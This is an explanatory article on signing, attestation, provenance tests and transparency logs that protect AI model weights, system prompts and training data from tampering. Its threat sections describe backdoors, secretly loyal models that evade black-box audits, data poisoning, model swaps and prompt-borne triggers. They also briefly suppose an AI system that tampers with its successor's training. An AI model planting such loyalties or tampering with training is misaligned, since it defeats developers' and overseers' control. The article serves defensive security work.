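# Cryptographic signing and attestation of system prompts, training data and model weights

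## What signing and attestation are meant to protect

Signing and attestation are cryptographic ways of checking that software is the version its maker approved. Software publishers have signed their programs for decades. The publisher attaches a value that nobody else can produce, and the user's computer blocks any program whose value does not match. AI developers have begun to apply the same methods to a model's files, its system prompt and records of its training data. They aim to detect changes the organisation did not approve, whether made by an intruder or an insider.

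### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A large language model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers called weights. To answer a question, a computer combines the words of the question with the weights in a fixed sequence of arithmetic to work out which words should come next. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, and nobody can identify a model's behaviour by reading them the way a programmer can identify a rule by reading a line of code.

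The weights get their values in training. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over a very large collection of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts that text well. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, mostly private sets of examples and human ratings to turn the text predictor into an assistant that responds in a particular manner and refuses certain requests. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. Training data shapes behaviour only through the weights, so deleting a bad document after training does not undo its effect.

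The system prompt is a standing text that the developer, or a business building on the model (the operator), places before the user's messages. It might give the assistant a name or forbid it to discuss a competitor. A new system prompt changes the model's behaviour immediately without altering the weights, and writing one requires only a text editor.

### Theft and tampering

Security specialists distinguish a system's confidentiality, which fails when an outsider obtains secret information, from its integrity, which fails when someone alters the system without permission. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the owner's copy working as before. An attacker who plants a hidden behaviour in the weights breaches integrity, even if nothing is stolen. In *AI Integrity*, a report aimed at US policymakers, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that the think tank RAND has given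 developers a framework for defending weights against theft, but that nobody has produced an equivalent for tampering. Signing is meant to protect integrity and does not keep a file secret. Anyone may download an open-weight model, so its weights are not secret and integrity is most of what remains to protect.

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it work for somebody else. Sabotage tends to show up in performance tests. A subverted model may have a crude political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. It may instead have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when triggered by something like an odd phrase or a sign that the model is working on government code. In the long run, they worry most about secret loyalties.

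*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the "principal", without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal may be a state, a company or a single executive. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose. It sorts loyalties by how widely they activate and how much freedom of action they involve. They range from a password that triggers a single fixed action to a model that assesses every conversation for chances to help its principal. A narrow loyalty triggered by a password is also a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme without a trigger.

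Researchers have built only the narrow kind so far. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained versions of Qwen-2.5, a family of open-weight models, to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models mostly failed to distinguish them from untouched models, and direct interrogation never worked, even when the auditors knew the loyalty's broad structure. However, manual checks of 20 responses per model found the trained behaviour in only 40% to 70% of responses, and the smallest untouched model also gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time under extreme prompting. Monitoring the training data did catch poisoned samples, which is a reason to keep trustworthy records of that data.

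The closest example of a secret loyalty in a public product is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users found it consulting Musk's stated views before it answered some political questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended. If the behaviour was unintended, it was not a secret loyalty as defined above, but outsiders could not have determined that from the answers.

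### Three ways in

An unapproved instruction can reach a running model through replaced weights, a replaced system prompt or untracked training data.

In a model swap attack, the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the approved one. In an essay that preceded the report, Banerjee points out that this bypasses every precaution a developer takes with data, because the model answering customers was never trained on the official training set, however clean that set may be. Both the essay and the report recommend signing records of each checkpoint and regularly comparing the weights in service with a reference fingerprint. Banerjee is less worried about cruder edits, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, because they leave obvious marks or make the model measurably worse than its saved checkpoints. But Banerjee would not be surprised if developers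 in a hurry skipped the comparison with those checkpoints.

Banerjee and Aarne's report mentions the swapped prompt only in a footnote, which says that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor. This combination deserves more attention because the weights would behave well in every test that lacked the trigger, and the prompt might look harmless to a reviewer who did not know the trigger. *Secretly loyal AIs*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, also lists the prompt as a route of attack, and rates hidden wording as far more plausible than a loyalty clause in plain text. Prompts are easy targets because they are short and staff edit them often. In 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change for some of Grok's public outbursts.

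Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main danger. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison pre-training data, but they won't know whether the text will get past the developer's filters. Poisoning post-training data usually requires inside access, and an insider can study the filters first. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which just 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

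From this, the paper estimates how good a filter would have to be. At about 1,150 tokens (word fragments) per document, 250 documents contain roughly 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of poison, an attacker must supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. A model with 5 trillion weights might train on 100 trillion tokens, of which the poison would make up 0.00029%. This calculation assumes that the 250-document figure, measured on models of at most 13 billion weights, holds for a model almost 400 times larger, which nobody has shown. But even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, the poison would be only about 0.03% of the data.

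There are few real cases, and the accounts of them do not quite agree. The report describes a deliberate attack in 2025, in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later let users bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Banerjee's earlier essay instead described Grok 4, which had absorbed so many of Pliny's posts that his name alone could switch off its safeguards. The essay called this an accident and said Banerjee knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned repositories.

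Signatures protect against some of these routes better than others. A swapped file can be detected because it won't match the approved one. But if a developer collects, filters and trains on poisoned text in the ordinary way, the developer will sign the resulting weights without knowing about the poisoning.

### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. States have money, undisclosed software flaws to exploit and a record of sabotaging industrial systems, and the diplomatic consequences of being caught are the main deterrent. Terrorist groups might also try, most likely by crudely poisoning public data. The report excludes ordinary criminals on the grounds that ransomware and theft pay better.

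Employees pose a different problem because they already have access. Banerjee and Aarne rate them moderately likely attackers, partly deterred by the threat of prosecution, and note that a foreign intelligence service may recruit them. They also count executives as insiders and single them out because a chief executive can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that should catch it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 LessWrong post, also puts company leaders and states at the top of its list, partly because senior leaders' jobs will be among the last that AI takes over.

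The last possible attacker is an AI system itself. Developers use models to write code and aim to automate AI research with them, so a model whose goals had diverged from its developer's would have many chances to tamper with its successor's training.

These actors could get a bad file past a signature check in very different ways. An intruder has to steal the signing key or bypass the check. An engineer, or an AI agent with an engineer's permissions, may be able to submit the file for signing through the usual procedure, and an executive may be able to order someone to sign it.

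### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a very different one. With the related function SHA-224, adding a full stop to "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" flips 111 of the 224 bits. Finding a file that matches a given SHA-256 hash by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

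A hash alone gives little protection if it is stored beside the file, since an intruder who changes the file can also replace the hash. A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone who needs to check the file. For a file *m*, the signer computes the hash *H(m)* and then a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *H(m)*). A checker recomputes *H(m)* from the file and runs Verify(public key, *H(m)*, *s*), which returns yes or no.

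Suppose a bank's assistant runs under a prompt file with the line "Never disclose a balance to a third party." The bank's release team hashes the file, signs the hash and installs the public key on its servers. An intruder then changes "Never" to "Always". When the server next loads the file, it computes a new hash, finds that the signature doesn't match, and does not start the assistant. The intruder cannot create a valid signature for the changed file without the private key. An older version of the prompt that was properly signed but later withdrawn would still pass, so the server must also check that the version is current.

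An attacker who prepares the file before anyone signs it has an easier task, because they can look for any two files with the same hash, one innocent and one harmful, and get the innocent one signed. For a 256-bit hash this takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far fewer than 2²⁵⁶ but still out of reach. With MD5, an older hash function, it was possible to forge website certificates this way until the end of 2008. The best practical attacks on SHA-256 work only on versions with about half of its 64 rounds.

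Signature schemes also depend on mathematics that nobody has yet broken, and AI systems are now used to look for weaknesses in it. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a way to recover private keys for HAWK-256 in under four hours on one server. HAWK-256 is a challenge version of a candidate signature scheme, and no production system relies on it. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, December 2026) covers another AI result, a method by which a future quantum computer could attack the signature standard ML-DSA, though the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

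A commitment lets a developer fix a text now and reveal it later, or reveal it only to an auditor. The developer joins the text to a long random number and publishes the hash of the result, keeping the text and number private. Later the developer gives both to the auditor, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. The developer cannot substitute another text without finding a different input that produces the same hash. The random number stops outsiders from discovering the text by hashing likely guesses, which matters for a text as short as a system prompt.

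### Two meanings of "attestation"

Writers on this subject use "attestation" to mean two things. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing how software is built, defines a software attestation as an authenticated statement about an artifact and distinguishes it from the remote attestation of trusted computing. Calling the first a "signed statement" and the second "hardware attestation" avoids confusion.

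A signed statement improves on a bare signature by making the signer's meaning explicit. SLSA explains that with a bare signature, the signer and checker must agree beforehand whether it means "we made this" or "this is fit for release", and each new meaning needs new keys. A signed statement identifies its subject, usually by hash, and makes a machine-readable claim, such as that a given build process produced the file or that a reviewer approved it. SLSA (2023) notes that in-toto, a widely used system for such statements, also has a project's owners define who may carry out each step. OpenSSF's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, uses the term in a more everyday sense, for a statement that someone has shown certain requirements to be met. A signature on such a statement proves who made it, but not that the claim is true.

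In hardware attestation, a machine reports on its own state. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary. A component that is hard to alter, such as code in read-only memory, measures the next piece of software before starting it, typically by hashing it. That software measures the next, and so on up to the operating system and, optionally, the application. The machine signs the measurements with a protected key and sends them to a verifier, which compares them with expected values and passes the result to whoever is deciding whether to trust the machine. Attestation is meant to establish that a system is in a good state "for some value of 'good'", as Birkholz and colleagues put it, and someone has to choose the expected values that define "good".

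Attestation can help keep a model secret. For example, a manufacturer can release the key to an encrypted model only to a device that passes attestation, so that not even the customer can copy the model. The same check can also protect integrity if the measurements cover the weights and the prompt as well as the operating system.

A signed statement can record past events, such as who approved a file or what data went into it, but the reader has to trust the signer. Hardware attestation covers what a machine has loaded and requires trust in the chip and its maker. Checking a deployed model usually requires both. *Sentry* (2025) argues that developers need checks at every step because attackers can alter machine-learning files at many stages. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) concerns one such step, quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory and so produces a file that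 the original signature does not cover. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that runs the training job itself and signs a record of the dataset, the settings and the resulting model.

| Question a checker may ask | Technique that addresses it | What the checker must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the approved bytes? | Hashes and a digital signature over the weights or prompt file | That only the approved signer can use the private key |
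| Are they the ones running? | Hardware attestation; repeated comparison of the weights in service with a reference hash | The chip, its maker and the choice of expected values |
| What were they trained on? | Signed records made during training, as in *AIBoMGen*; commitments to the dataset | That the record is complete, and that someone examined the data |
| Who approved them? | Signed statements from named people; a rule that several must agree; public logs | That the signers checked the model and acted independently |
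| What are they for? | None directly: a developer can sign a statement of purpose, but only study of the model and its makers can test it | The honesty of the developer and the skill of the auditors |

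## Signing model weights and tracing where they came from

A downloadable model is usually a folder containing the weights, which may fill dozens of files, along with settings and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, working through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), have built software that signs the whole folder at once. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version in April. That June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the software's file format, OMS.

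### How OMS signs a model

To sign a model, the publisher runs a program that hashes every file in the model's folder and lists each file's path and hash in a manifest. The program signs the manifest with a private key. It then saves the manifest, the signature and anything else needed to verify the signature, such as a certificate, in one small file called a signature bundle. The bundle sits beside the model's files, so the publisher does not have to alter them.

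To check the model, a user's program verifies the signature on the manifest, then recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the one listed in the manifest. The check fails if any file is missing or its hash doesn't match. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM model. The user signs the model, verifies it and deletes one settings file, and the second verification fails.

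Red Hat explains why simpler schemes work badly for models. If a publisher signs each file separately, somebody can combine properly signed files from different releases into a model that nobody released. Signing the whole folder as one block means that a user who needs a single file has to fetch and hash everything. A manifest avoids both problems. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that download sites often store the same model in several formats, and a manifest lets users check only the format they load.

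The signature protects only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights but leave out templates and settings, which people keep editing after release. The paper's attack used those unsigned files and would have failed if the publisher had signed the complete release and the user had checked it when running the model. OMS can cover a complete release, but according to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 of the software added an option to ignore files that the manifest does not list. The option is useful when a folder contains stray notes, but it also lets unsigned templates and settings go unchecked. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, a guide to signing the instructions and scripts that extend AI agents, recommends leaving the option off for production releases unless there is a documented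 reason to use it.

### What each kind of key asks a checker to trust

With a plain key pair, the checker has to get the right public key from a reliable source. A copy inside the bundle is not enough, since a forger could include their own. The checker also has to trust that the publisher has kept the private key secret throughout its use. A thief who copies the key can produce valid signatures until the publisher has warned every user. Publishers can reduce this risk by keeping the key in a dedicated hardware device, which OMS software has supported since version 1.1.0.

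With a certificate, a third party called a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a particular organisation. The checker can then trust one authority instead of collecting a key from every publisher. However, intruders sometimes break into authorities, as they did at the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011. A publisher can also sign its own certificate, but this gives the checker no more assurance than a plain key.

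Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software, removes the need for long-lived keys. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works for models. The publisher logs in through an account with a company such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token proving the login. The publisher's computer generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority issues a certificate that links the key to the account and typically expires after 10 minutes. The computer signs the manifest and submits the signature and certificate to Sigstore's transparency log, which returns proof that it has recorded them. The publisher no longer needs the private key, and users can verify the signature long after the certificate has expired.

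With Sigstore, the checker must know which account should have signed, because a valid signature from an unfamiliar address proves only that somebody controlled that address. The checker also relies on the login provider, the certificate authority and whoever watches the log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as a defence against a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name, though the log does not block the release and the company will find out from it only if somebody there checks. Sigstore can tie the certificate to the training job instead of a person. If the checker accepts only that identity, an engineer cannot produce an acceptable signature from a laptop, but someone who controls the training job still can.

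None of these options shows where a user got the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a package uploaded to two sites carries identical Sigstore signatures, so the signatures cannot show which site a copy came from. The paper treats this as a gap, and it is one for anyone investigating how a bad package spread. But it is mostly an advantage for integrity, because a user can download a signed model from an untrusted site and still detect changes.

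### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a company that signs models routinely. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, though Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* says the signing began in July. Users check the signatures against NVIDIA's own certificate. The catalogue includes models that other companies trained, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on one of these models shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but it is not evidence that the original developer trained those exact weights.

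Checking signatures is less routine than signing. NVIDIA's NIM, a software package for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums. But NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate manual task, in which the user looks up the model's version, downloads the model, signature and certificate, and runs another program. All three come from NVIDIA's catalogue service, so an intruder who controlled it could replace them together, and only a user who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice.

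*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) likewise finds that producers have started signing models but that signature checks during download are still enforced manually. The closest it finds to an automatic check is an add-on for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. The add-on, which Red Hat includes in one of its products, verifies a model's OMS signature before a program marked for checking can start.

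Public model hubs, where anyone can share a model, have made less progress. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes work with Kaggle, a hub owned by Google, on signing each model automatically at upload under the uploader's login. The hub checks the signature and displays the result. The case study describes OMS as integrated into Kaggle but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype, so it is unclear how many Kaggle models are signed. If a hub signs automatically, someone who can upload with stolen credentials can probably also sign as their owner. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention that researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the best-known hub.

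Hugging Face has an older feature that lets publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of the platform's models were signed this way. The main repository for Python software also saw little use of its signature feature and dropped it in 2023, partly because many of the signatures could not be verified. Publishers on the main repository for Java do sign, because it requires them to. These cases suggest that most publishers will sign only if the platform requires it or does the work for them.

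Google, Meta and Microsoft staff contributed to the OMS standard, and an Anthropic employee co-chairs CoSAI's technical committee. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these companies sign their own most capable models. When a developer offers a model only through its website or API, customers never receive the weights, so they have nothing to check even if the developer signs every checkpoint internally.

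The software is still young. Version 1.0.1 fixed a bug that could make the command-line program report that verification had passed when it had failed. The program also returned a success code to any script that called it, so an automated system that relied on that code could have accepted a tampered model. Version 1.1.1 followed in October 2025, and its download page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still listed the software as alpha.

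### What the Coalition for Secure AI wants added

CoSAI wants publishers to make three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim is a signature over the files themselves. A provenance claim records that a model came from a particular process and inputs. A property claim attributes some quality to the model, such as a benchmark score. Users decide which signers to trust and stop trusting any they catch lying. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but someone still has to discover by other means that a claim is false.

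CoSAI arranges these practices in three levels. At the first, an organisation signs its models. At the second, it links each model's signature to the signatures of the models and data it was built from. At the third, it publishes detailed statements that software can act on, for example by rejecting any model trained on untrusted data. The OMS software does the basic signing today, and its developers aim to support signed provenance statements in later releases.

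CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, ideally at the end of training, and again at publication, because an insider could alter the weights in between. NVIDIA describes signing just before publication, which would miss such a change. Google (2025) promoted the signing library as a way to verify that an application uses exactly the model its developers created, but this works only if they signed the model when they created it. For users, CoSAI recommends checking the signature after download and again just before loading the model into memory. It also suggests rules that signatures cannot enforce, such as a ban on pickle, a file format that can run hidden code when opened.

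CoSAI oversells the benefits in one place, telling producers that signing makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails. A signature could help a producer show that somebody else altered a model. But if the signed model was faulty, the signature would be good evidence that the producer released it.

### The cost of hashing a very large model

Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge the objection that model signing may cost too much to be practical, and they tested it. Their program splits a large file into chunks of 1 gigabyte, C₁ to Cₙ, hashes the chunks in parallel and then hashes the list of results:

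H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

The symbol ‖ means the program joins the values end to end. The table gives some of their timings on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory. The last column is size divided by time.

| Model | Size of all files (GB) | Time to hash (seconds) | Speed (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 | 0.88 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 1.05 | 28.5 |
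| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 | 167 | 1.6 |
| falcon-180B | 334 | 266 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 | 1,941 | 1.2 |

The speed drops sharply once a model is too big for the server's memory, because the program then has to read from disk. The cryptography adds very little time. Signing took about half a second on top of the hashing, most of it spent contacting the log, and verifying a signature took about 6 milliseconds.

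Hashing time matters little to a publisher. Hashing a 1-terabyte file took 13 minutes, while saving it took 69. The time matters more to an operator who wants to start a new server quickly or check thousands of models regularly. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that a company with 10,000 model variants averaging 50 GB would need 50 to 100 hours to hash them one after another on ordinary processors.

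Two projects try to speed this up by hashing on the GPU, the chip that runs the model. Standard SHA-256 works through a file in order, with each step depending on the one before, so it makes little use of a GPU's thousands of parallel threads. *Sentry*, from Purdue University, instead cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each block separately. It then combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs and repeating the process on the results until a single hash remains.

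GPUs also scatter a model's layers around their memory. Copying the layers into one place before hashing took an extra 8.6 GB for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights. Hashing them in place, using a table of their addresses, took only 54 MB and was usually the fastest method. Sentry can also produce a separate hash for each layer. This is slower, but it lets an auditor see which layers changed, which is useful when someone has fine-tuned only part of a model. Because training programs shuffle datasets, Sentry adds up the hashes of individual records in a way that does not depend on their order.

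Sentry was up to 269 times faster than an ordinary processor when using SHA-3, a hash function that processors run slowly. With SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions for, it was at most about 30 times faster on the same GPU and 52 times faster on a data-centre GPU. The comparison program also hashed sequentially, taking up to 26 seconds on GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model. Meiklejohn and colleagues' parallel program hashed a 14 GB model in under a second, though on a different machine, so Sentry's advantage would probably be smaller against good parallel code. GPT2-XL was the largest model tested, and it fits easily on one GPU. Sentry also copies the private signing key into GPU memory, so the key loses the protection of a dedicated device.

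Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, are as concerned with security as with speed. If a CPU checks the weights and then sends them to the GPU, an attacker may be able to alter them after the check. Hashing them on the GPU would close this gap. Much of the case for speed is theoretical. They argue that a GPU that reads 3 terabytes of memory per second could check a terabyte-scale model in seconds. But the weights have to reach the GPU first, and at 32 GB per second, the paper's figure for that connection, a 100 GB model takes about three seconds to arrive.

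The design is also incomplete, because the hardware attestation it relies on needs an Intel feature that the paper lists as a future capability. The sample code reads the model file once to check it and again to load it, which leaves a gap between the two reads of the kind the design is meant to remove.

### Why training is harder to check than serving

A model's weights normally stay the same while a developer serves it, so the operator can check them against a stored reference hash at every startup or every night. Sentry produced identical hashes on four types of NVIDIA GPU, so one reference hash can cover a mixed set of machines. If the serving software rounds or converts the weights as it loads them, the operator needs a second reference hash for the resulting weights.

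The weights change at every training step, and so does their hash. An intruder's edit also changes the hash, and no one can tell from the hash alone whether a change came from an ordinary update or an edit. The hash after step 1,001 can't be predicted from the hash after step 1,000, so checking it would require repeating the step with the same data and settings.

Developers can still protect saved checkpoints while training is paused. Spoczynski and Melara sketch a training program that hashes each checkpoint when saving it, records the step number and the responsible party, and signs the hash. If the program checks that signature before resuming from the checkpoint, it will detect any edits to the stored file. It won't detect tampering while training is running, because it will save the altered weights as the next checkpoint and sign them.

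In October 2024, news outlets reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had dismissed an intern for sabotaging an AI project. *Sentry* cites the case as evidence that users should verify a model every time they load it. Such checks would have helped if the intern had edited saved files, but not if the intern had interfered with training. Meiklejohn and colleagues are more careful, and present model signing as a defence against tampering at or after upload.

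### Adapters, quantized copies and fine-tuned descendants

Many people change a model before they use it, for example by fine-tuning it on their own examples or quantizing it to fit a smaller machine. Either change produces a new file that the original signature does not cover. A user cannot tell from a failed signature check whether somebody compressed the model or put a backdoor in it.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model's behaviour. If the operator merges it into the model, the result is a new file that the base model's signature does not cover. If the operator keeps it separate, the base model still passes its signature check. This could mislead a careless checker, because the adapter also affects every answer. Spoczynski and Melara argue that a checker needs to verify both parts and a cryptographic link between them. They add that some services combine models,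 adapters and prompt templates at runtime, and that current systems cannot attest to the combination.

CoSAI proposes that whoever changes a model sign the new version and record what they made it from. Suppose a hospital downloads a signed model with hash A, fine-tunes it on medical notes and gets a file with hash B. The hospital signs a statement that it made B from A by a given process. A clinic that receives B can check the hospital's signature on the statement and the original developer's signature on A. At 6 milliseconds each, 50 signatures would take 0.3 seconds, so these chains seem unlikely to slow deployment, though Spoczynski and Melara worry that they will when dozens of parties have signed. Missing records are a more serious problem, because a clinic cannot trace a model back past a supplier who recorded nothing, and CoSAI expects many suppliers to offer only basic signatures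 for some time.

The clinic also has to trust the hospital's claim about the link between A and B. Quantization, the subject of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, is easier to check than most changes. If the conversion program always gives the same output for the same input, anyone with the original can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Repeating a fine-tuning run takes far more computation and requires the training data, which a hospital could not share.

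### Testing ancestry without a signature

Researchers have developed statistical tests that examine the models themselves for evidence that one was derived from another. The tests need no signature, and some work without the cooperation of the person who made the suspected copy.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models started from separate random weights. Assuming they did, the test generates altered copies of one model that would have been equally likely, and measures how closely each copy resembles the other model. In the usual form of such a test, if *k* out of *T* copies are at least as similar to the other model as the original is, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*T* + 1). If none of 99 copies is as similar, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that two unrelated models would look this much alike at most 1% of the time.

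Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its weights, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test that compares the models' internal activity instead. The test gives no exact p-value, but in their experiments it reliably identified related models and located the parts they shared. For example, it identified the parts of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to initialise the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, and the layers that StripedHyena-7B shares with Mistral-7B. It still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

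Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, also compare weights directly. Even unrelated language models share some structure because of their standard design, so the method subtracts that structure and compares what remains, layer by layer. On test sets of small networks and GPT-2 models, the resulting score separated fine-tuned, pruned, quantized and adapter-merged descendants from unrelated models without error. It also separated them from distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's answers without inheriting its weights. On ten public checkpoints related to or resembling LLaMA-2, it correctly identified three as related and seven as unrelated. This sample is small, and seven correct rejections alone are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 35%. The method also requires the two models to have compatible structures.

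When a suspect model's weights are secret, testers can only examine its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test based on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly. The tester sends the same varied prompts to the suspect, its supposed parent and a set of unrelated control models. If the suspect agrees with the supposed parent much more often than with any control, the tester concludes that one derives from the other. The result depends on choosing good controls, and a distilled model could agree with its teacher without having inherited its weights.

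*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the original developer's record of the training data and its order during training. The method gives exact statistical guarantees, but it requires either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models. Outsiders can run it only if the developer reveals part of the record. The paper suggests disclosing only the order of a harmless portion, such as Wikipedia articles.

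These tests complement signed lineage claims, because a company can sign a false claim that it trained a model from scratch, and a statistical test may show that the claim is false. The tests are much less useful against tampering, because they are designed to recognise a descendant even after extensive changes. A model that somebody has fine-tuned to contain a backdoor should still pass as a descendant of the original.

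## Public logs that expose hidden changes

A valid signature shows that a key holder approved a file, but not what else the same key has signed. A developer could sign two different models as version 2.1, then send one to the auditors and most customers and the other to a single government department. Both would pass a signature check. An insider with access to the key could also secretly sign an altered model. A transparency log makes both actions much harder to hide, because users accept a file only if its record appears in a public list that anyone can read and nobody can alter without detection.

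Google gives a similar reason for logging some of its Android apps. An attacker who gained use of the company's signing key could produce a malicious app that passed every signature check, but the app would be missing from the log. Google logs apps in a separate process from signing, so the attacker would have to subvert both, and adding the app to the log would leave public evidence.

### How a Merkle tree works

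Transparency logs usually keep their entries in a Merkle tree, the structure that *Sentry* uses to combine the hashes of a model's blocks. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, define the version that website certificates use. Take a log with four entries, e₁ to e₄, each recording one release. Hashing them in pairs leads to a single value, the root R₄:

h₁ = H(0 ‖ e₁), and likewise for h₂, h₃ and h₄

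h₁₂ = H(1 ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(1 ‖ h₃ ‖ h₄)

R₄ = H(1 ‖ h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The 0 and 1 are single bytes that mark whether the input was an entry or a pair of hashes. Without them, somebody could pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. Changing one character of e₂ changes h₂, which changes h₁₂ and then the root, R₄. Any other change to the list would also change the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. Suppose a user has entry e₃ and the root R₄. The log sends two hashes, h₄ and h₁₂. The user computes h₃ from e₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂. If the result equals R₄, the entry is in the tree. The log operator could fake a proof only by finding two inputs with the same hash.

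A consistency proof shows that a log's operator has added entries without changing the older ones. Suppose the log now has seven entries, and a checker kept the root R₄ from when it had four. The first four entries form the left half of the new tree, so the operator only has to send the hash of the right half, h₅₆₇. The checker computes H(1 ‖ R₄ ‖ h₅₆₇) and compares it with the new root. If the operator had changed or removed any of the first four entries, the values would not match.

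The proof is longer when the old log did not exactly fill one half of the tree. If a checker last looked when the log had three entries, the log sends h₃, h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇. The checker rebuilds the old root from h₁₂ and h₃, then the new root from all four hashes.

These proofs stay short even for very large logs. For *n* entries, an inclusion proof needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof needs at most one more. Doubling the size of the log therefore adds one hash to each proof. Proving that an entry is in a log of a billion entries takes about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, while sending the hash of every entry would take 32 GB.

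### Tree heads, monitors and witnesses

The log's operator regularly signs the current root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed tree head commits the operator to the whole list. A monitor is a program that downloads every entry, recomputes the root to confirm that it has the complete list, and looks for entries that should not be there. Anyone can run one, but the organisations named in the entries are best placed to do so, because only they know which releases they meant to make.

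A dishonest operator can evade the monitors by keeping two trees, showing the victim the one with the bad entry and everyone else the one without it. Each tree has valid proofs and signed tree heads, so neither side notices anything wrong. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not prevent this "split view", and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Apple, which decides which certificate logs its devices trust, forbids operators to present conflicting views of the tree, but someone still has to detect violations.

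Two people can catch a log operator showing them conflicting versions of the log by comparing their signed tree heads. If the tree heads have the same size but different roots, or if the operator can't produce a consistency proof between them, the operator has cheated, and the signatures are the evidence. However, a victim's phone has no routine way to compare its tree head with a monitor's.

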